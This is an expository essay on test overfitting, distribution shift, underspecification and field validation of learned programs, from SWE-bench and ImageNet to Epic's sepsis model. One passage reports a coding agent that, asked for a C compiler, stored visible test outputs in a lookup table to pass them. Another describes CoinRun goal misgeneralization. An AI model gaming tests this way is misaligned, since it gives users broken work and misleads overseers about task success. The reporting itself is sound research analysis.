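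Language models overfit to visible tests as well. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had a model write both a patch and a test for each of 449 tasks, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the patches. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model's own test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the model's own test (33.0%) failed the hidden ones.

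Ahmed and colleagues then let Claude revise the patches that had failed its own test. Another 22 passed after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Withholding the test's code and reporting only whether a patch had passed didn't solve the problem. In one version, eight of 14 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. These numbers are small, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. The study also didn't separate bad patches from bad visible tests, and a model that misreads a problem may write a patch and a test that share the same mistake.

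*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing whole programs, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each of the 30 tasks came with a description and visible tests of individual features. The hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query.

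The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but differed widely on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method used with it. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its separate features did not share the information they needed to work together.

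In the most extreme case, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search method discarded it because the lookup program scored higher on the visible tests.

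Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. The name fits the lookup table better than the database. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking. SpecBench's hidden tests are also harder than its visible ones, so a programmer of limited ability would show a gap without cheating. When Zhao's team added combined tests to the visible set, the database's gap shrank from 35 points to nine, but the C compiler's grew by 25 points.

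Visible tests can help an agent for legitimate reasons. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied agents that handle a series of requests on the same project. The tests for the current request stayed hidden, but leaving the tests for earlier requests in the project raised the pass rates of two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, by four to five points. The agents could tell from the earlier tests when they had broken something, and also learned names and conventions that later tests relied on.

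### Why image classifiers fared better

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images for years, and many suspected the scores had become meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by gathering new test images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

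The classifiers' rankings mostly held, however, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If reusing the test set had caused heavy overfitting, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

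*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found a similar result. Each competition used one dataset for the public leaderboard and a separate one, used once, for the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two datasets showed little sign of substantial overfitting, which agrees with Blum and Hardt's replay of a single competition.

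Code benchmarks fared worse partly because their grading is stricter. An image classifier is one program, scored by the share of many thousands of images it gets right. Adding images from the same source makes that estimate more precise but doesn't tend to lower it. On a code benchmark, each task produces a new program that must pass every test, so a single counterexample turns a success into a failure. If the old tests are kept, adding new ones can lower the score but never raise it. The faulty ten-bit adder would score about 99.95% if it were graded like an image classifier, but under HumanEval's grading it would pass until the tests included a pair of inputs that triggered its fault, and then it would fail. The fall in scores on HumanEval+ could therefore have happened without any overfitting.

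Coding models can also have more access to the answers than image classifiers or Kaggle competitors had. The image classifiers learned from a fixed training set that excluded the test images, and Kaggle kept its final answers private. Language models train on large amounts of public code, which can include the repairs that a benchmark asks for. A coding agent can also run visible tests and edit its program until each one passes, while a Kaggle competitor sees only a score for the whole set of answers.

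### The case for requiring proofs

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues conclude from this history that benchmarks should require a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. They argue that researchers keep strengthening test suites and finding new errors in programs that had passed, and that random tests easily miss rare faults. They add that no finite list of tests covers an unlimited set of inputs, and that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A proof avoids this last problem because the checker only has to verify an argument about one particular program.

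The largest fall in scores that Liu and colleagues reported with HumanEval+ was 28.9%, on a measure that gives a model 100 attempts per task. GPT-4 lost about 14% of its passing programs. In UTBoost's published rankings, scores fell by less than three points. Some accounts somewhat overstate these effects, saying that HumanEval+ broke about a third of passing solutions and that UTBoost showed scores to be inflated by six to seven points.

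Amrollahi and colleagues also measured how often models could prove their own code correct on two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. Each task is a single function in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model wrote a program from a formal specification. If the program passed Lean's basic checks and the tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification. If those failed, it had 50 more to prove that some input gave a wrong answer. Every program ended in one of five groups.

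| Outcome | Meaning | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline failure | Lean rejected the code before any test | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Test-caught bug | The program failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Confirmed correct | The model proved that the program meets its specification | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Confirmed false positive | The program passed the tests, but the model proved it wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
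| Prover-limited | The program passed the tests, and the model proved nothing either way | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |
| Total | | 189 | 153 | 189 | 153 |

Of the 382 programs that passed their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 proved 66 correct and none wrong. The other 316 were left unproved, but nothing in the experiment shows that they contain faults. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of them are probably correct, and say they measured missing evidence rather than the error rate of tests. Newer models have overtaken the two used here, so the undecided group would probably be smaller today.

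To show that proofs could catch faults in real software, the team wrote Lean specifications for six past bugs from SWE-bench projects, chosen from about twenty attempts. One bug was in a function that lists the rearrangements of a sequence in which no item keeps its place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. The faulty code passed the project's tests but did not satisfy the Lean specification.

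Defenders of testing can reply that better tests would have caught it too. A test with the team's own counterexample, the two-item sequence 1, 0, would have been enough. HumanEval+ also supports this reply, since 16 well-chosen tests per task were almost as effective as 764. Amrollahi and colleagues agree that stronger tests are worth having and close many practical gaps, but they object that no number of tests can guarantee correctness for every input.

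How much a benchmark's wrong verdicts matter depends on what it is used for. Someone comparing language models can tolerate some wrong verdicts, provided that they don't favour one model over another. Under the SWE-ABS tests all 30 systems changed rank, but the old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82. Someone who needs a particular program to be right has a harder problem, because passing a stronger suite doesn't show how many faults remain. UTBoost, for example, found problems with only 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-ABS later found wrong patches in 251.

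A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. The specification for the rearrangement function is incomplete, like the Dafny specification that an empty list could satisfy, because a function that rejected every candidate would meet it. The team left this gap deliberately to isolate one bug, but reviewers of a proof-based benchmark would have to look for such gaps in specifications, as they now do in tests.

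## How a change of inputs breaks the guarantee

The bounds for held-out tests assume that users' inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Distribution shift is any difference between testing and deployment in the distribution of inputs or in the right answers to the same inputs. Researchers classify shifts by which probabilities change. *P*(*x*) is the probability of an input *x*, *P*(*y*) is the probability that the right answer is *y*, and *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer to a given *x*. For addition, *P*(*y*|*x*) is always 0 or 1, but for an X-ray it can fall in between, because two doctors may label the same image differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' performance, lists covariate shift, label shift and concept shift as the three standard forms.

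In covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes but *P*(*y*|*x*) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. Dim, low-contrast images become much more common, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

In label shift, *P*(*y*) changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Suppose a screening program misses 10% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones. If 1% of the patients in the test are sick, the program's error rate is about 1.1%. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, the error rate is 5.5%, although the program handles each group as well as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between label shift and covariate shift subtle. The mix of inputs usually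 changes in both, but under label shift *P*(*y*|*x*) changes too. For example, the same borderline scan is more likely to mean illness in the clinic than in the test.

In concept shift, *P*(*y*|*x*) changes but *P*(*x*) does not. For example, a newsletter that one person wants to read may be spam to another. An adder's users might decide to drop the eleventh bit of every answer. An adder that was correct before would then be wrong on 49.95% of all pairs, although the inputs had not changed. Comparing unlabelled inputs can reveal the other two forms of shift, but a tester needs new labels to detect pure concept shift.

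### What a random split leaves out

Developers often obtain held-out data by splitting one pool of examples at random. This makes the training and test inputs alike, but the test can't cover anything the pool lacks. Suppose a shop has recorded a million sums, each adding two numbers below 512. The faulty adder makes an error only when the total is 1,024, and no total in this pool exceeds 1,022. The adder would score 100% on any random part of the pool, and testing it on more of the shop's sums wouldn't reveal the error.

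*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports a similar problem with two-digit addition. The full set of two-digit sums covers every rule for adding one column of digits, with or without an incoming carry. A simple program that assembled these rules from its training examples correctly answered every sum in a random held-out set. It failed when the researchers instead withheld whole patterns, such as chains of carries.

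A pool can also contain a misleading clue, which a random split puts in both the training and test data. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examined a collection of children's chest X-rays used to train programs to recognise pneumonia. Within the training pool, properties of the image files alone predicted the labels almost perfectly. The same method failed on the collection's separate official test set.

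Random splits are still appropriate for some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of programs that learn from tables of data, uses them when a program will run on inputs from the same pool as its training examples, such as when it labels a historical set of transactions. If the program will predict later transactions, the tester should hold out the most recent ones. If it will handle new patients, all of one patient's records should stay on the same side of the split. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, also suggests splitting by date and warns that random splits can give optimistic results. But these alternatives imitate only the changes the tester has anticipated, and proofs that cover a modelled shift have the same limit.

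### A bound from the ratio of probabilities

If the right answers stay the same, a short calculation limits how much the error rate can rise. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of an input in the test and *q*(*x*) for its probability in deployment. Let *w* be the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) for any input. Then *q*(*x*) is never more than *w* times *p*(*x*), and adding up over all the inputs that the program gets wrong gives

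deployment error = Σ *q*(*x*) ≤ *w* Σ *p*(*x*) = *w* × test error.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) uses this bound to show that learning remains feasible when the ratio is limited, although it needs more training examples as the ratio grows. If no input is more than *w* times as likely in use as in the test, the 3/*k* bound from *k* error-free tests becomes 3*w*/*k*. When *w* is ten, the faulty adder's error rate can rise from 1/2048 to at most about 0.5%.

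Now suppose that one call in fifty adds 1 to 1023 and the other calls are uniformly random. The faulty adder gets this sum wrong, so its error rate in use is at least 1/50, about 40 times the 1/2048 in the test.

The ratio bound is useless here. A uniform test picks this pair with probability 1/1,048,576, so *w* is about 21,000. Multiplying *w* by 1/2048 gives a bound of about 10, but no error rate can exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 63 million error-free tests, sixty times the number of possible pairs. The bound is weak because it covers the worst case, in which the program fails on exactly the inputs that have become more common. If the frequent sum were 2 + 2, *w* would be the same, but the faulty adder's error rate would fall slightly.

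If an input occurs in use but has no chance of appearing in the test, the ratio is infinite and gives no bound. The shop's records, for example, contain no numbers of 512 or more. If 30% of the sums at a new branch include such a number, a program that scored 100% on the shop's records could get all of those sums wrong. The tester can still apply the ratio bound to the inputs that the test could have included, but must then add the whole 30% to the result.

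### Equal scores, different programs

The correct adder and the faulty one both score 100% on the shop's records, so a developer can't use the score to choose between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many programs with about the same held-out score. These programs may behave very differently on other inputs. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers used as starting weights, determine which program the developer gets.

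D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate *β* at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days *D* for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits *β* = 0.2 and *D* = 10 as well as it fits *β* = 0.6 and *D* = 2. With the first pair, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only about 1.5%. Medical data on how long patients stay infectious would help to choose between the two versions, but holding out some of the early counts wouldn't, because both versions predict those correctly.

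The team also analysed a simple neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Two networks with different random weights had almost the same error on ordinary test inputs. But a small change to the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's weights, roughly tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's.

Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading clue in the data. Doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around a suspicious patch of skin before it is photographed. A program must use the ink to get the best possible held-out score on such images, so retraining it on the same images would tend to reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retrained copies can fail in different ways, and one that works well in deployment may score just as highly on the held-out test as the others. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between copies of image,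 language and medical programs that were trained with only small variations.

The probability ratio *w* limits how much these differences matter. If two programs each have a held-out error rate of *e*, they disagree on at most 2*e* of the test inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. They therefore disagree on at most 2*we* of the inputs in deployment. When *w* is small, it makes little difference which program training returns, but the held-out score does not limit how often the programs disagree on inputs that the test could not include.

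### A bound based on disagreements

The ratio bound depends on the single input whose probability has grown the most. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound that depends instead on how the programs available to training differ from one another. Let *H* be the set of programs that training could return. Any two programs in *H* disagree on some share of the test inputs and some share of the deployment inputs. Let *G* be the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of programs. Let *λ* be the smallest total of test error and deployment error that any single program in *H* achieves. Then, for every program in *H*,

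deployment error ≤ test error + *G* + *λ*.

The proof compares any program with the reference program, the one that achieves this smallest total. In deployment, a program can be wrong only where the reference program is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the test is at most the sum of their error rates there, and in deployment it is at most *G* higher than in the test. Adding the reference program's error rate in deployment gives the bound.

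In the example where one call in fifty adds 1 to 1023, no disagreement rate can change by more than two percentage points, so *G* is at most 0.02. If *H* includes a correct adder, *λ* is zero and the bound is about 2.05%, almost exactly the faulty adder's error rate in use, whereas the ratio bound gave no information. The new bound can also be useful when some deployment inputs could never have appeared in the test, and *λ* accounts for changes in the right answers.

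A tester can estimate *G* from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The harder they are to separate, the smaller *G* is likely to be. The pneumonia researchers applied a similar check to their X-rays. Given one image from the training pool and one from the official test set, the classifier identified which was which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% after the researchers shuffled the set labels. But if a classifier finds no difference, a better one still might, and finding the best possible classifier is generally impractical. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) state in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing distances of this kind can take exponential time even for halfspaces, which are programs that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

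*λ* is harder still to estimate, because it depends on the right answers to the deployment inputs, which the tester doesn't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term". A simplified version of an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), shows why the bound must include it. Suppose the inputs are numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the right answer is "no" for odd numbers and "yes" for even ones. The test uses only odd numbers, and deployment only even ones. Each program in *H* answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" from there on. Two such programs disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost as many odd numbers as even ones, so *G* is only 0.002. Yet the program that always answers "no" is right on every test input and wrong on every deployment input. The bound still holds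 because *λ* is 1.

The same paper proves that no learning method without labels from deployment is guaranteed to succeed just because *G* is small and the right answers are unchanged. A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment inputs, but this can make the error much worse. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In theory, there can also be failures that no feasible amount of sampling would find.

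*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the bound by showing how to train a program so that its own error on the original distribution no longer adds to the total. The trained program's disagreement rate with each program in *H* on the new inputs should be no higher than the other program's training error plus a small margin. A learner can check this without labels from deployment. But the bound still includes *λ*, and Stavropoulos notes that nobody can generally estimate *λ* without those labels.

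### Accepting or rejecting the new inputs

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed an approach that avoids computing the distance between the two distributions. A learning procedure receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment. It either accepts the new inputs and returns a program for them, or rejects them. It must meet two requirements with high probability:

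- Soundness: if the procedure accepts, the program has a low error rate on the new inputs.
- Completeness: if the training inputs and the new inputs come from the same distribution, the procedure accepts.

Completeness is necessary because a procedure that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness must hold for any distribution of new inputs. An error is "low" if it is below a chosen limit *ε*, provided some program in *H* is correct on both distributions. Otherwise, the permitted error also depends on *λ*.

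Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient procedures of this kind for neural networks. The networks output numbers, so the paper measures error by the typical size of a mistake (the square root of the average squared error). An accepted program's error is at most the best training error of any network in the class, plus *λ*, plus *ε*. One of the procedures works as follows:

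1. Draw labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs as reference points. Reject if any new input lies outside the region known to contain the training inputs.
2. Fit a program to the labelled examples. Its output is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training reference points.
3. Draw fresh inputs from both distributions and measure their similarity to all the reference points.
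4. Compare the average square of every possible weighted sum of these similarities on the two sets of fresh inputs. A single matrix calculation covers all the sums. Reject if any average is more than a tiny fraction larger on the new inputs.
5. Otherwise accept, and return the program with its outputs limited to the permitted range.

Some network in the class has the smallest combined error on the two distributions, and a weighted sum of similarities can approximate it. The difference between that sum and the fitted program is also a weighted sum of similarities. If no such sum is much larger on the new inputs than on the training inputs, two programs of this form that agree closely on the training inputs will also agree closely on the new ones. This condition resembles the ratio bound, but it compares the sizes of differences between programs instead of the probabilities of single inputs.

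The guarantee covers only networks with a fixed number of layers and limited weights, and the function inside each unit must be Lipschitz, meaning that its output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For the procedure above, the training inputs must lie in a bounded region, and no weighted sum may get most of its size from very rare inputs. A second procedure allows unbounded training inputs if extreme values are rare enough. Neither procedure requires any assumption about the new inputs, but both need limits on how large the right answers can be, including those in deployment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

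Running time also limits the procedure. When the training inputs are bounded, it is efficient for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. For general Lipschitz networks, the running time can grow exponentially as *ε* shrinks, and much faster than that as the number of layers increases.

The procedure also doesn't validate a network someone has already trained. It fits its own program and guarantees that program's error relative to the best networks in the class. Acceptance doesn't rule out concept shift either. If only the right answers have changed, the inputs look the same, so completeness requires the procedure to accept. The guarantee still holds, but only because *λ* has grown.

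Rejection doesn't mean that a program would fail, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the first procedures could reject after even a tiny shift, and describes more tolerant versions that must accept some small shifts.

Some methods reject individual inputs instead of the whole set. They return a program and a filter. The filter must reject only a small share of the training inputs, and only a small share of the new inputs may both pass it and receive a wrong answer. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that an efficient method for rejecting whole sets could be turned into an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs, if it worked for every training distribution. When the whole-set method rejects a set, it has detected a difference between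 the new inputs and the training inputs. Applying it repeatedly divides the inputs into regions, and the filter rejects the regions where new inputs greatly outnumber training inputs.

Researchers believe that filtering individual inputs in this way is computationally intractable in general, even for halfspaces. If so, the equivalence means that efficient procedures for rejecting whole sets need assumptions about the training data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues got around this limitation for halfspaces by letting the learner request the right answers to inputs of its choice before it sees the new inputs.

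## Experiments and field studies in which the inputs changed

The bounds describe the most accuracy a program can lose under a shift, but a real program may lose much less. To measure the actual loss, researchers run the program on changed inputs and check its answers. They do this in controlled experiments, where they change one property of the inputs and hold the rest fixed, and in field studies, where they follow a program into use and several things usually change at once.

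### Formulas unlike those in training

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, designed a task small enough to measure how far each test problem lay from the training examples. They trained transformers to take 1,000 pairs of numbers, each an input *x* and a formula's output, and write a formula that reproduces them all. The formulas apply basic arithmetic and five functions, such as sine and logarithm, to *x*, using at most six operations. The team listed all such formulas, then discarded duplicates and those with too few valid outputs, which left about seven million.

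They measured the distance between formulas in two ways, by behaviour (the shapes of the formulas' graphs) and by structure (the patterns of operations inside them). For example, *x* + *x* and *x* × *x* have almost the same structure, but the graph of the first is a straight line and the graph of the second is a curve.

The first experiment changed only how often different kinds of formula appeared. One training set of a million formulas gave extra weight to unusual behaviour, and another to unusual structure. A third, which the team calls "diverse", sampled across distinct behaviours and the different formulas that produce them. Each training set had a matching held-out test of 1,000 formulas. The table shows the share each network solved at the first attempt.

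| Training set | Diverse test | Unusual-behaviour test | Unusual-structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Unusual behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Unusual structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

If each network had been judged only on the test that matched its training, the network trained on unusual behaviour would have seemed the best by far. On the other two tests it solved only about 10%. The diverse network never reached 20%, but its score dropped very little when the test changed.

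The second experiment included formulas of a kind that training had left out entirely. The team found the centre of the whole collection, trained a network on formulas from the nearest 80%, and tested it on held-out formulas from the same region and on formulas from the outer 20%. When distance was measured by the formulas' behaviour, the network solved 13.1% of each group. When it was measured by their structure, the network solved 18.8% of the inner group and 13.0% of the outer group, a relative drop of about 30%. Allowing ten attempts per formula raised these two rates to 41.6% and 30.5%, and larger networks didn't eliminate the difference.

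The ratio bound is uninformative in both cases, but only the change in structure reduced performance. The outer formulas might have been harder in themselves, but the first experiment is some evidence against this, because the diverse network did as well on unusual structures as on its own test.

Many of the failures were near misses. In each test of 1,000 formulas, the networks produced invalid syntax in only about 20 to 26 cases. In the other failures, the best wrong attempt often had a mean squared error of around 0.01 or less, so its graph nearly matched the right one. A tester who compared the graphs by eye or allowed a small tolerance could have accepted a wrong formula. After a shift, the formulas that a network solved tended to be closer to its training examples than the ones it failed on. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the networks were partly interpolating between training formulas.

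These networks had at most eight layers and wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning, so the percentages don't apply to current coding models. The absolute scores also depended heavily on the training data. When the team kept only one formula for each behaviour, the best score fell from about 30% to about 2%. The team attributes the drop to the loss of alternative formulas, but the training set was also ten times smaller.

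### Longer inputs

Learned programs often receive longer inputs in use than any they saw in training. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that transformers can get worse at long inputs as training continues. With weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, scores on a benchmark of long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but the score fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem.

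The paper attributes the decline to the networks overfitting to the length of their training texts. Testing on held-out texts of that length doesn't reveal the decline, so a developer who uses such tests to decide when to stop training may train too long.

Some networks fail altogether on longer inputs. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), networks trained only on final answers scored no more than 0.04, on a scale where 0 means guessing, when tested on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. Longer training examples may be the best remedy. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, find that lengthening the examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

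### Fifty copies with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues measured the effects of underspecification with stress tests, sets of inputs altered or chosen to probe a particular weakness. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would differ by roughly ten points. Accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

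The drop in the average shows that pixelation makes the task harder. The wider spread is the evidence of underspecification, because it shows that the training data left the response to pixelated images largely to chance. Other changes affected the spread less. With altered brightness, the average was 60.7% and the standard deviation only 0.3 points.

Copies with similar overall accuracy can also differ in their answers to individual images. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but pairs of copies disagreed on an average of about 51% of the images, compared with 24.5% for standard images of the same kinds of object.

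The problem also appeared in medical programs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that detects eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Their scores varied more on these images than on the standard test. The new test had 287 images and the standard test had 3,712, but a statistical check indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference. The team also built 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure, using different but closely related genetic markers. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.135.

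### A coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to control the character. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to make actions that lead to a reward more likely. The network was rewarded for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

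In those levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Testing on new levels from the same generator wouldn't show which rule the program had learned, just as testing on the shop's records couldn't distinguish the correct adder from the faulty one. When the team put the coin in random places, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. The team calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the program keeps its skills after a shift but acts as if the reward were for something else.

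This behaviour would also fit the rule "go to the wall at the end", so the team tested that rule by making the wall permeable. The character reached the wall in 114 runs and went straight through every time. A second part of the network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different rules, and neither was the intended one.

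Success rates alone can make such a program look better than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and tested the trained program on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The program collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But a script that chose at random among rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The program's small advantage could come from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck.

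Several members of that team were promoting a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI. The method produces two possible rewards, and a person uses example images to pick the right one. It raised the success rate to 71.70%.

Changing the training levels also works. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels greatly improved the results. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere.

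Training examples sometimes leave the right answer ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to steer through mazes to a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which is an error only if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than colour.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, sells hospitals a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually score such programs by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

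Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert level the study examined, the program missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

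Much of the difference came from a change in what counted as the right answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated each from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. This is concept shift between the developer's test and the hospital's, and the patients also differed.

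Different definitions don't explain all the variation between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In one of the sepsis studies, AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The table compares Epic's figures with the results in use, which are pooled where there was more than one study.

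| What the tool predicts | Studies | Patients or hospital stays | Epic's AUC | AUC in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care or death (deterioration index) | 7 | 542,983 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 922,754 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life index) | 3 | 217,885 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 93,863 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
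| Death in intensive care | 1 | 63,775 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Two of the six tools came within 0.01 of Epic's figure, so a move to new hospitals doesn't always cause a large drop in performance. The choice of patients also affects the comparison. The end-of-life index had an AUC of 0.82 among 215,731 older adults, but 0.71 and 0.73 in two much smaller studies of cancer patients. Ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are seriously ill, and the pooled figure of 0.76 combines these groups.

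Epic released a second version of the sepsis program in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites, and it did better than the first version in all four health systems. Each health system had adjusted the program to its own past records before using it, which made the training data more like the patients it would be used on. The study therefore can't show how well the unadjusted program would have done.

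Even when a model has a good AUC, a hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases at Emory's threshold. With each site using the threshold that caught 60% of its own cases, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

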